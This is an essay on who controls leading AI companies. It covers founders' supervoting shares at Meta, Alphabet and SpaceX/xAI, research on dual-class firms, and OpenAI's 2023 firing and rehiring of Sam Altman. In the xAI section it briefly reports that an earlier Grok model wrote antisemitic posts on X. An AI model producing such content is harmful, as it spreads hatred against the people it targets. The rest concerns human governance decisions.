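An American company can incorporate in any state, wherever its staff work, and that state's law governs relations between its shareholders, directors and officers. This gives founders bargaining power over states. In 2025 Musk and Zuckerberg threatened to move companies out of Delaware, and the state changed its law to make it easier for insiders' deals with their own companies to survive court challenges. In *Who Will Control AI?*, an article for the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform, Renta (2025) calls this a race to the bottom. By then xAI was a Nevada company, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had moved to Nevada and was urging others to follow.

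The rules on insiders' deals matter a great deal at Musk's companies because he is often on both sides. He controlled both companies when xAI bought the social network X in March 2025, and again when SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026.

SpaceX left Delaware for Texas in 2024. Texas lets a listed company require shareholders to own up to 3% of its shares, alone or as a group, before they can sue directors on the company's behalf. SpaceX chose the maximum, a stake worth about $53 billion at the expected offering price of $135 a share. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists only one investor besides Musk with that much, a group of funds linked to Antonio Gracias, a director who might therefore be a defendant.

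Investors who pooled their shares and reached 3% would still struggle to win a lawsuit. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Texas has written the business judgment rule into statute, and the investors would also have to prove something like fraud or a knowing violation of the law. They would normally have to make their case in a specialist Texas court, without a jury, and they couldn't bring a class action.

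An ownership threshold for lawsuits stops someone with ten shares from tying up a company with a weak claim, but lawsuits also make documents public. Outsiders know a good deal about how OpenAI's founders argued over control because Musk sued Altman.

SpaceX has also made it very hard for shareholders to put a proposal to a vote. They must have held 3% of the voting shares for at least six months, and they must solicit support from holders of at least 67% of the votes. Musk has about 82% of the votes, so no other shareholder can meet the 67% rule without asking him for support. Shareholders can still nominate directors without meeting these requirements, but Musk can outvote them.

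### Votes, boards and the power to dismiss

Different people may control a company's votes, choose its directors and have the power to dismiss its chief executive:

| Company | Who holds the votes | Who appoints the board | Who can dismiss the chief executive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, 60.8% | Zuckerberg, through his majority | The board, but Zuckerberg can replace the directors |
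| Alphabet | Larry Page, 27.4%, and Sergey Brin, 25.3% | Page and Brin, if they agree | The board |
| SpaceX (owns xAI) | Elon Musk, about 82% | Musk | Holders of most of the supervoting shares, which means Musk |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, on the choice of directors | The OpenAI Foundation | The board |
| Anthropic | Seven founders jointly, 50.1% on most matters | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority; shareholders, led by the founders, elect the rest | The board |

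At all five companies, the directors can legally overrule the chief executive on a particular decision, such as whether to release a model. Zuckerberg or Musk could then remove the directors who had overruled him, whereas Altman and Amodei would first have to persuade the foundation or the trust that the directors were wrong.

Someone can run a company while owning very little of it. Amodei owns only about 2% of Anthropic, according to a report in The Information cited in Reuters' *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*.

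### Zuckerberg's majority at Meta

In April 2026 Meta (2026) said it had released the first model from its Superintelligence Labs. Zuckerberg said the company was on track to bring "personal superintelligence to billions of people". Barchart reported that at the annual meeting in May he described four opportunities in AI: improving Meta's apps and advertising, agents for individuals, agents for businesses, and hardware.

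At most large companies, directors know that shareholders may replace them if plans like these go badly, so they have a reason to question the chief executive closely. Meta's shareholders can't replace its directors. Meta's annual report, quoted by the investor group ICCR (2026), lists Zuckerberg's control among the risks of owning the company's ordinary shares.

His majority also lets him spend heavily on projects that may take years to pay off. Reality Labs, the division that makes headsets and smart glasses, accounted for 18% of Meta's costs in 2025, or about $21 billion. Most chief executives who spent that much outside the main business would worry about investors campaigning for board seats, but Zuckerberg doesn't have to. He can be just as patient with AI.

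Meta's board defends the arrangement by saying it lets directors and managers focus on the long term. That is reasonable, and the arrangement could even favour safety, because Zuckerberg could hold back a dangerous model for a year without fearing a shareholder revolt over the lost revenue. But if he wanted to release the model, investors couldn't vote him out, and Meta has no foundation or trust to choose directors who might object.

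Meta counts eleven of its twelve directors as independent, and legally they could dismiss Mark Zuckerberg. He could then use his votes to remove them, or wait and elect replacements when their one-year terms ended. Directors may also hope to work for him. Dina Powell McCormick left the board in December 2025 and now has a senior management job at Meta, helping to lead its computing team.

### What the other shareholders wanted

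All ten investor proposals put to Meta's shareholders in May 2026 failed, according to the company's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). One, which asked for equal votes for every share, received 1.31 billion votes in favour and 3.65 billion against. About 3.42 billion of the votes against were presumably Zuckerberg's. *Meta AGM Results*, by a corporate governance blogger, estimates the results without his shares. The analysis of Alphabet's meeting includes a similar estimate, which leaves out all the supervoting shares.

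| Proposal | Official support | Estimated support without those shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta: one vote per share | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Meta: report on oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Meta: data protection assessment for AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Alphabet: one vote per share | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Alphabet: report on oversight of AI data use | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet: report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
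| Alphabet: make AI oversight a formal duty of the audit committee | 3.7% | 11.5% |

These are estimates, because neither company publishes voting results by share class. They assume that insiders voted every supervoting share the way the board recommended.

Outside investors clearly want equal votes. They also seem to have opposed all five proposals on AI, so founder control wasn't what defeated those proposals. The results are a poor guide to how investors would vote on a dangerous model, because most of the proposals asked only for a report or an assessment, and some were about privacy. Some investors may also not bother to study a proposal that is certain to lose. A one-vote-per-share rule would make Zuckerberg answerable to outside investors, but they mostly bought the stock to make money, and there is little sign here that they would use more power to make Meta or Alphabet more careful.

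The founders' votes made more difference on other matters. Without the supervoting shares, most votes at Alphabet would have been against executive pay. At Meta, John Elkann would have received less than half the votes for another term as a director. He had attended only about 70% of meetings the year before, which Meta attributed to unavoidable conflicts.

### Musk's rights at SpaceX

SpaceX, a rocket company, bought xAI, one of the leading AI developers, and sold shares to the public in June 2026. Before the offering, Fortune (2026) reported Musk's voting power as 79%. The Council of Institutional Investors put it at 88.4%, and SpaceX put it at 82.4%, or 82.3% if the banks handling the sale used their option to buy more shares. SpaceX's figure includes 1.3 billion supervoting shares, which carry about a fifth of all the votes. Musk can already vote these shares, but he will keep them only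 if he meets performance targets and other conditions.

That majority would let Musk elect the whole board, and SpaceX's charter gives him further protection. Holders of supervoting shares alone elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, as long as any of those shares exist. On a board of nine, they would choose five. So even if SpaceX issued enough ordinary shares to end Musk's overall majority, he could still choose most of the directors and remove them at any time without giving a reason.

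The charter also requires a majority of the supervoting shares to remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, and he controls more than 90% of them. A group of people who oversee investment funds complained in a letter reported by Fortune that "as a mathematical matter" he would have to vote against himself to be removed. Lucian Bebchuk, a law professor at Harvard, called the provision "not common" and noted that boards usually keep the formal power to remove a chief executive, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*.

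The power to dismiss Musk would matter even though he could replace a board that turned against him, because directors could use it before he had time to respond. If Meta's directors dismissed Zuckerberg over a dangerous release, an interim chief executive could halt it, and Zuckerberg would have to reverse that decision in public. SpaceX's directors could tell Musk to stop a release, but they couldn't replace him.

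SpaceX also does not have to give its board much independence. Stock exchanges normally require a listed company to have a majority of independent directors, and to have independent committees nominate directors and set executives' pay. They exempt companies in which one person has more than half the votes, and SpaceX said it would use some of these exemptions.

Besides SpaceX, Musk runs Tesla, which is working with SpaceX on AI projects. SpaceX's charter also allows him to own businesses that compete with it. SpaceX, which Musk controls, is both a competitor of Anthropic and one of its main suppliers. It has a contract to provide Anthropic with computing power for $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

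In July 2025, before the merger but already under Musk's control, xAI released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without publishing a report on its safety tests. The company had just been forced to delete antisemitic posts that an earlier version of Grok had written on X. TechCrunch reported that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI, and that one called the release reckless. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a description of the model and its tests about six weeks after the release.

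Outsiders don't know whether Musk or xAI's directors discussed waiting. Founder control also doesn't explain the whole episode. OpenAI, whose chief executive lacks such control, had released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, arguing that the model wasn't among its most advanced. Musk's control mattered more once people complained. The critics worked for rival companies and couldn't make xAI publish anything, and no xAI shareholder could outvote Musk. California's later rule on publishing safety frameworks applies regardless of how many votes a founder has.

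### Google DeepMind, and a founder without votes

Page and Brin founded Google, but Sundar Pichai runs both Google and Alphabet. The founders together held 52.7% of Alphabet's votes in April 2026. Neither has a majority alone, so other shareholders could decide the result if the two disagreed. Renta puts the founders' voting power at 90%, which is roughly their portion of the supervoting shares.

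Larry Page and Sergey Brin sit on Alphabet's board and, with chief executive Sundar Pichai, make up its executive committee, which didn't meet in 2025. Brin has been working with Google's AI researchers since about 2023. Even so, the two founders let Pichai run the company, while keeping the power to replace the board that employs him.

Demis Hassabis, by contrast, founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and Google bought it in 2014. He continued to run the laboratory, one of the best in the world, but he no longer had any votes that could protect it from Google.

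The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating with Google for more independence. One of their ideas was a legal structure like those nonprofits use. They thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the systems they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that spring, and Hassabis told his staff that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

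DeepMind had little to bargain with because it had been losing hundreds of millions of pounds a year and depended on Google for money and computing power. Hassabis and his colleagues could have resigned, but they would have left behind the laboratory they were trying to protect. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined organisation, which was much larger than DeepMind and more closely tied to Google's products.

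It isn't clear that the public would have been safer if Hassabis had won independence for DeepMind. An independent DeepMind would have needed somebody to oversee him, and directors he had helped to choose might have been a weaker check than Google. It would also still have needed a great deal of money. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the legal structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and argues that all three put financial interests ahead of their missions when the two conflict.

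But independence would have changed who could overrule Hassabis. If he refused to release a model today and Pichai wanted to release it, Pichai could replace him. Alphabet's board could stop Pichai. Page and Brin could replace the board if they agreed to.

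## Are companies better run when their founders cannot be removed?

Meta's board defends Mark Zuckerberg's voting majority by saying it lets the company plan for the long term. If that's right, investors in similar companies should earn good returns. Economists have tested this for decades, mostly by studying the share prices of dual-class companies, which have supervoting shares. They have found some support for founder control in young companies, but less as companies age. Their findings are limited to investors, though, and the dispute over AI is largely about how AI companies affect other people.

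### Returns on technology listings

Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, keeps the standard records of companies that list in the United States. In *Initial Public Offerings* (2026), he counts 37 dual-class companies among the 90 that listed in 2025. Of the 31 technology companies that listed that year, 15 were dual-class, compared with one of 48 in 2006.

Ritter also calculates what investors earned. He assumes they bought at the end of the first day's trading and held for three years, or until the shares left the exchange. He compares their return with that of an established company of similar size and ratio of market value to book value.

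| Listings from 1980 to 2024 | Companies | Average three-year return against similar companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | +18.6 points |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | −2.4 points |
| Other industries, dual-class | 615 | −12.1 points |
| Other industries, single-class | 5,304 | −13.8 points |

Dual-class technology companies beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points, but outside technology the extra votes made hardly any difference. A defender of founder control could argue that technology founders know more that outsiders don't, so protecting them from removal is more valuable.

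However, the two technology groups come from different periods. By Ritter's yearly counts, nearly half of the dual-class companies went public between 2015 and 2024, compared with 7% of the single-class ones. About a fifth of the single-class companies went public in 1999 or 2000, near the peak of the dot-com bubble. Comparing each company with a similar one probably removes only part of this difference in timing. A few enormous successes can also pull up an average across 309 companies.

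Founders of the most sought-after companies can insist on keeping control, so success may lead to control rather than the reverse. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026), a survey of the field, describes evidence for this from Aggarwal and colleagues. Founders are more likely to keep control when private investors have plenty of money for their industry, presumably because they can more easily refuse to go public. Founder control also became more common among software companies after cloud computing reduced the amount of capital they needed.

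Selection on visible quality can't explain all of Ritter's result. If buyers could see that these companies were better, they would have bid up the price on the first day, and later returns would have been ordinary. Perhaps the founders knew their companies were better than they looked, and so held out for control.

Or perhaps buyers paid less because they feared being stuck with a bad founder. Anderson, Ottolenghi and colleagues (2025) argue that outside shareholders in dual-class companies earn a premium for taking this risk. Adams and Ferreira report an estimate of about 2.5 percentage points a year at family-controlled ones. Such a return compensates investors for risk, so it isn't evidence of good management.

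### Why control might help, and why it might stop helping

*Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (Goshen and Hamdani, 2013) makes the best-known case for founder control. A founder may have a plan that will eventually pay off but be unable to prove it to investors, because it rests on judgment rather than on facts they can check. If early results look poor, investors who can dismiss the founder might end a good plan, and a founder who expects this might choose a safer, less valuable one from the start. A founder with control can carry on, and if the plan works, all shareholders gain in proportion to their shares.

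Goshen and Hamdani use "vision" to mean any strategy that the entrepreneur genuinely believes will beat the market. Plenty of people believe in bad strategies, and supervoting shares protect founders with bad strategies just as well as founders with good ones.

Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017), in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, accept that founder control may be worth having when a company lists, but argue that the case for it weakens with time. The founder's special skills matter less as the business matures and its markets change. Founders also tend to sell shares while keeping their votes, so they lose less money when they run the company badly or for their own benefit.

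Founders are unlikely to give up control voluntarily, even when it has become harmful. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a company worth $100 billion, and giving every share an equal vote would raise its value to $110 billion. The founder would gain $1 billion and the other shareholders $9 billion. If being in charge is worth more than $1 billion to the founder, he or she will keep the extra votes. Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore want extra votes to expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders unconnected with the founder vote to extend them.

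### How the value of control changes with age

Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2022), in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, tested the argument about time on American companies that listed between 1980 and 2019. They measured value with Tobin's q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets, and set out the trade-off like this:

q(dual-class) = q(single-class) + V + A

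V is the value that the founder's protected vision adds, and A, a negative number, is the value lost through the founder's misuse of control. If V shrinks and A grows more negative as the company ages, a dual-class company will start out worth more than a similar single-class one and end up worth less.

They paired 563 dual-class companies with single-class companies in the same industry that had listed within two years of them and had similar assets and profits. At the end of the year of listing, the dual-class companies had an average q of 3.20, against 2.81 for the single-class companies, a premium of about 14%. The premium faded over the next few years. From about the seventh year the dual-class companies were worth less than the single-class ones, and the gap in q settled at around 0.2. In two of three further tests, the discount appeared only after nine years.

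The early premium came mostly from companies whose founders still held a top job, especially younger founders. Adams and Ferreira put the cut-off at 49. Zuckerberg fits the pattern, since he was 28 when his company listed in 2012, but by the same pattern his control should have begun to cost shareholders some time ago. SpaceX has only just listed, but Elon Musk is in his mid-fifties and so above the cut-off. These are averages, and individual companies may differ.

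Cremers and colleagues warn that selection could produce the same pattern. Investors who were excited about some companies may have paid high prices and accepted the founders' terms, then calmed down.

In *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares*, Kim, Levit and Michaely (2026) deal with this by following companies that changed their voting rules, using records from 1971 to 2022. About 230 companies switched from equal votes to dual-class shares, and about 350 went the other way. Before switching, these companies' value and patent output moved in parallel with those of companies that didn't switch. After companies adopted dual-class shares, their q rose by 0.21 compared with companies that didn't switch. Most of the gain lasted about five years and it had vanished by the tenth, but they kept producing more patents. Companies that gave up dual-class shares produced fewer patents, and their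 value fell temporarily.

Kim and his co-authors explain this with a model in which the founder first decides how hard to work, and later diverts some of the company's cash to personal ends. The diverted fraction at time t is

b(t) = φ(1 − e^(−τt))

where φ is the most the founder will ever take and τ is how fast the founder becomes entrenched. If φ is 10% and τ is 0.1 a year, the founder takes nothing at first, about 5% after seven years and never more than 10%. With equal votes, shareholders would dismiss the founder once the hard work was done. The founder can see this coming and works less. Supervoting shares protect the founder's later rewards, and so encourage the effort that creates something worth diverting.

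This is a stronger design than comparing different companies, but the companies still chose when to switch. Many of the switches are probably also decades old, because since 1994 the American exchanges have barred listed companies from reducing existing shareholders' votes.

The two studies point to different policies. Cremers and colleagues think their results support a vote on ending the extra rights after seven years. Kim and colleagues worry that a founder who expects to lose control will put in less effort from the start. They found that ending dual-class shares lowered company value at first, except at companies with sunset clauses, where it had no visible effect. They suggest that the founders of those companies had invested less. But investors who knew the end was coming may also have priced it in years before.

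Investors seem to think the answer depends on the company. Lel, Netter and colleagues (2025) looked at how the stock market reacted to news that made dual-class shares more or less likely. Prices generally rose when such shares became less likely, but investors favoured them at well-governed companies that do a lot of research. AI companies do a lot of research, but it is harder for investors to tell whether they are well governed.

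### Votes without ownership

How much of the company founders own may matter more than how many votes they have. *Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) examines American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002, in which ownership and voting power can differ. In its simpler calculations, a company's value rose with insiders' claim on its profits and fell with their voting power.

They then tried to rule out the possibility that a company's value was affecting its ownership. According to Adams and Ferreira, the result for votes mostly disappeared and the result for ownership largely held up, though the method was shaky. Many of the companies were family firms or media companies, which are very different from today's technology start-ups. A cautious reading is that outside shareholders do better when insiders have a lot of their own money at stake, and that nobody has shown how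 much harm the extra votes do by themselves.

On that reading, SpaceX looks better than Meta. Musk has a claim on about 42% of SpaceX's profits, whereas Zuckerberg owns 13.5% of Meta's shares. Anthropic's founders will have a much wider gap between votes and ownership. The single share that gives them their majority carries no right to profits and has no fixed time limit. Lichtenberg also reports that each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

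### Do protected founders stay longer?

Supervoting shares seem to do less to keep chief executives in their jobs than both sides of this debate tend to assume. *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms* (Aran, Broughman and Pollman, 2025) covers 79 venture-backed dual-class companies that listed between 2002 and 2020. Their chief executives lasted longer than those at similar single-class companies, but mainly because the single-class companies were bought more often. In a later version of the study, which Adams and Ferreira summarise, the chance that a chief executive would resign or lose the job in a given year, leaving takeovers aside, was 7.0% at dual-class companies and 7.6% at the others. Chief executives were about equally likely to leave after bad results at both kinds of company.

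Adams and Ferreira studied 3,290 companies that listed between 2000 and 2025 and also found no clear difference. In the ten years after listing, chief executives could expect to serve 6.2 years at dual-class companies and 6.5 at single-class ones. At both kinds of company, founders lasted about a year longer than other chief executives.

These findings are less reassuring about Zuckerberg or Musk than they look, because a founder whom nobody can dismiss may still lose interest and choose to leave. Aran and colleagues add that founders with many votes often keep their influence after stepping down, for instance as chair of the board.

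Most dual-class companies also don't have an irremovable founder. In one large sample that Adams and Ferreira discuss, covering listings from 1988 to 2017, only about a third were founder firms, and in nearly 60% the chief executive controlled less than a tenth of the votes. Adams and Ferreira could confirm only 21 founders who were still chief executive eleven years after a dual-class listing. Too few people are in Zuckerberg's position for us to learn much about them from statistics.

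### Are founders good at the job?

Research on founders as chief executives, regardless of their voting power, has found mixed results. In a 2009 study of large American companies, the economist Rüdiger Fahlenbrach found that investing equally in all the founder-run companies from 1993 to 2002 would have beaten the benchmark by 8.3% a year. The advantage fell to 4.4% after he adjusted for other differences between the companies. Founder-run companies also spent more on research.

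Victor Bennett, Megan Lawrence and Raffaella Sadun found that manufacturers run by their founders had the lowest scores for everyday management of any ownership type. The survey they used covers practices such as setting targets, monitoring work and rewarding staff.

Both can be right. Fahlenbrach studied founders who had already built some of the largest companies in the country, and his sample didn't include founders who had failed, while the survey covers many ordinary firms. Founders may also be better at choosing what to bet on than at routine management. That would be awkward for an AI company, because much of safety work is routine. Someone has to run tests on time, record incidents and make sure bad news reaches the people who can act on it.

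### Good for shareholders, good for everyone else?

Even perfect evidence about share prices would leave out most of what people fear from AI. If a company makes a fortune by releasing a dangerous model early, its shares go up. Harm to outsiders lowers the share price only if investors expect it to cost the company money, through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. No company could compensate the victims of the worst disasters, so its shareholders would lose less than the public. In *The Social Costs (and Benefits) of Dual-Class Stock*, Shill (2023) criticizes the whole debate for focusing on whether founder control suits investors.

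Some scholars think that ordinary investors would look after the public better than founders do. Battocletti, Enriques and Romano (2022), in *Dual Class Shares in the Age of Common Ownership*, point out that large funds own shares in almost every company, so when one company harms the wider economy, the funds lose money on their other investments. Battocletti and Romano (2022) contrast BlackRock, which manages trillions of dollars across thousands of companies, with Zuckerberg, who has nearly all his wealth in one. All three scholars would limit dual-class shares at companies that could cause widespread harm.

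The argument fits an AI race quite well. A founder with everything in one company loses badly if a rival gets ahead, while a fund that owns all the listed competitors cares much less about who wins. But most outside investors at Meta and Alphabet apparently opposed this year's shareholder proposals on AI. A fund also bears only financial losses, and it might expect its other holdings to profit from rapid deployment.

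Diversified investors also can't require directors to consider their wider interests. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a Meta shareholder argued that directors should run the company for investors who also own the rest of the market. A Delaware court rejected this argument in 2024. As *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) explains, directors are free to reduce the harm their company does to others, but shareholders can't use fiduciary duty to make them. The judge thought governments should deal with such harm through other laws. In *Controlling Externalities*, Dharmapala and Khanna (2026) conclude that controlling shareholders, such as founders, usually have little financial reason to take account of harm to outsiders.

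Founders care about more than money, though, and control makes it cheaper for them to act on what they care about. Suppose that holding back a model would cost a company C in profit, and that its founder owns a fraction s of the shares. The founder personally loses sC. If being careful is worth V to the founder, as a matter of conscience or reputation, the founder will wait whenever

V > sC

At Meta, a delay that cost $10 billion would cost Zuckerberg about $1.35 billion. The other shareholders would lose the remaining $8.65 billion.

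The same calculation applies to a founder who wants to be first. If rushing a release is likely to lose the company money, the founder again bears only the fraction s of the loss, and may think the glory is worth it. Harm to the public doesn't enter the calculation unless the founder cares about it.

A founder who is free of investor pressure can spend more on safety or less. *Controlling shareholders and sustainable corporate governance* (Pacces, 2024) argues that such freedom can help with climate change, where big investors struggle to commit to research that is uncertain and unprofitable for years. Much AI safety research has the same problem, and a committed founder could pay for it over investors' objections. Musk's example is less comforting. Most people would probably want to know who could stop a robot army, but when Musk asked for more control of Tesla in 2025, he told investors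 that he was uneasy about "building a robot army here and then being ousted".

Research by Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, which the Adams and Ferreira survey cites, found that chief executives affect a company's performance more when they have more power, especially if they are founders. A founder's aims therefore matter more than an ordinary chief executive's. The pledges by Anthropic's founders therefore have both an advantage and a drawback, because as they give away their shares, they will lose less of their own money from a costly delay or a costly mistake.

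## Why could OpenAI's board not make its dismissal of Sam Altman last?

In November 2023 Sam Altman had no supervoting shares to protect him and no majority on OpenAI's board, and the directors had a clear legal right to dismiss him. They dismissed him on a Friday, and by the following Tuesday night they had agreed to take him back.

If a chief executive without founder control is that hard to remove, giving every share an equal vote won't be enough to make the heads of AI companies answerable to their boards. How worrying this is depends on why the dismissal failed, and the people involved still disagree about that.

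### From Friday to Tuesday

In 2023 a nonprofit governed everything OpenAI did, including the subsidiary that sold ChatGPT. Its board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked at the company. The other three, who owned no shares in OpenAI, were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board.

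On 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders removed Altman as chief executive and as a director. They also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as an employee. OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had found Altman "not consistently candid" with it, and that this made it harder for directors to do their job. The announcement gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

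Brockman resigned that day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported three more departures, including that of research director Jakub Pachocki. Altman set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house in San Francisco. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, whom Mowshowitz quotes, report that Altman's phone records show more than twelve hours of calls a day. When he texted Murati to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she replied, "Sam this is very bad," in an exchange that jurors saw in 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

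That weekend the remaining directors spoke to Dario and Daniela Amodei about merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI. Sutskever, who opposed the idea, said in a 2025 deposition that the other directors were much keener on it and Toner seemed the keenest. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Toner replied that she hadn't set up the call and that he was wrong about the others' support. The talks soon ended because Anthropic saw practical obstacles.

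OpenAI's executives warned the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would betray its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner answered that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. She had a point, because the board's duty was to benefit humanity whether or not the business survived. But her answer was a bad way to win over people who had spent years building the company. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that these weren't among them.

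On Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Within hours Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft. On Monday nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed the letter threatening to follow them. Sutskever signed it too, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

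Late on Tuesday, 21 November, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman got his job back at once but did not rejoin the board until March 2024.

### The complaints and Altman's replies

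Much more evidence about the dismissal came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), Sutskever testified that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. At the independent directors' request, he had prepared a 52-page document that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He did not show it to Altman, because he believed Altman would find a way to make the board's discussions "disappear".

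Murati made a similar complaint, testifying that Altman would tell one person one thing and someone else "completely the opposite" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Sutskever gave the example of Altman telling him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run.

Altman denies that he lied. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told him that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all said under oath that he had lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman said he wasn't aware of their testimony but disagreed with it. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that he attributed the dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

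The directors also complained that Altman had left them out of important decisions. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT in 2022 without any communication with the directors. Taylor and Summers had already answered this criticism in The Economist in 2024, writing that ChatGPT began as a research project and used a model that had been available for more than eight months. That is a fair defence of the decision to release it, since nobody expected the product to change the industry, but it doesn't explain why nobody told the directors.

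Some of the complaints were about safety. Farrow and Marantz report that Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India before completing a required safety review, and that Altman failed to mention this during many hours of briefings. McCauley learned of the release from an employee as she was leaving a meeting. Sutskever's document also accused Altman of misleading Murati about whether the company's lawyer thought a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed to go through an internal safety board. OpenAI mainly responds to such complaints by citing a later review, which found that safety concerns did not cause the dismissal. Even if that finding about the directors' motives is true, it doesn't tell us whether Altman withheld information.

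Dario Amodei had an older grievance, over Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI in 2019. Before the deal, he asked Altman to protect a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-minded rival that was close to building AGI. Altman agreed. Amodei later found that the deal let Microsoft block mergers, which he thought defeated the promise's purpose. He says Altman denied the clause existed even as Amodei read it aloud. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

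At the trial, Molo also raised Altman's finances. Altman had told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, without mentioning an indirect interest through another company. He has invested in companies that do business with OpenAI. Altman replied that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and stepped aside from decisions where appropriate.

### How good was the evidence?

Sutskever's document had a serious weakness, because much of it came from one person, Murati, who had supplied most or all of the screenshots. The document alleged that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever didn't check it with Lightcap or ask the lawyer about the GPT-4 Turbo incident, and he conceded in his deposition that he didn't know whether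 the model had gone through the safety board.

Sutskever said he hadn't spoken to the people named in the document because it hadn't occurred to him. He had suggested that the directors talk to some of them, but he didn't know whether they had. He hasn't withdrawn his conclusions, but he now says that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation" and that the board rushed because it was inexperienced.

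Murati testified that she too wanted Altman to remain chief executive, and that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification because she feared the company was about to fall apart. Her complaints about him could still be true, since someone can think her boss is deceptive and prefer him to the collapse of the company. But the directors had built much of their case on her evidence, apparently without making sure she would support their decision.

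Several of the witnesses had reasons to be unfair to Altman. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. Murati and Sutskever both left to found competing AI companies. But Sutskever estimated that his remaining stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, so he could lose a great deal of money by damaging the company. The testimony is much stronger evidence that Altman's colleagues distrusted him than anything the board published in 2023, though it is harder to establish whether he meant to deceive them.

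The trial did not settle that question, because the jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. The finding was only advisory (Michigan Public, 2026), but the judge accepted it and dismissed his claims. The ruling cleared neither Altman nor the directors who fired him. Even if Musk had sued in time, the jury would not have had to rule on the firing, because his case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose.

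### WilmerHale's review

After Altman's return, the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, with Taylor and Summers overseeing the work. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

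According to the summary, the directors had acted within their discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They had moved quickly, without warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond, and had not expected to destabilise the company. OpenAI presented the findings as a vindication of Altman, and he rejoined the board the same day.

The summary is less favourable to Altman than that suggests. A board can dismiss a chief executive because it no longer trusts him, even if he has done nothing that obliges it to. "Breakdown in trust" could also mean that Altman misled the directors or that they misread an overworked executive.

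A written report with the full reasoning might have helped outsiders decide between these possibilities, but WilmerHale gave its findings only orally. Many current and former employees told Farrow and Marantz that they were shocked at how little OpenAI disclosed. Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his return had received the oral briefings. A person with direct knowledge of the matter called that "an absolute, outright lie". Some directors thought the doubts might require another investigation.

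A board can have good reasons not to write such a report. Musk's lawyers, for example, would have wanted a copy, and witnesses may speak more freely if they don't expect their words to be used in court. But a board that has accused its chief executive of a lack of candour, and then reinstated him, has an unusually strong reason to explain its conclusions in writing. Without a report, later directors who wanted to know whether the pattern was continuing would have had no written findings to compare with his behaviour.

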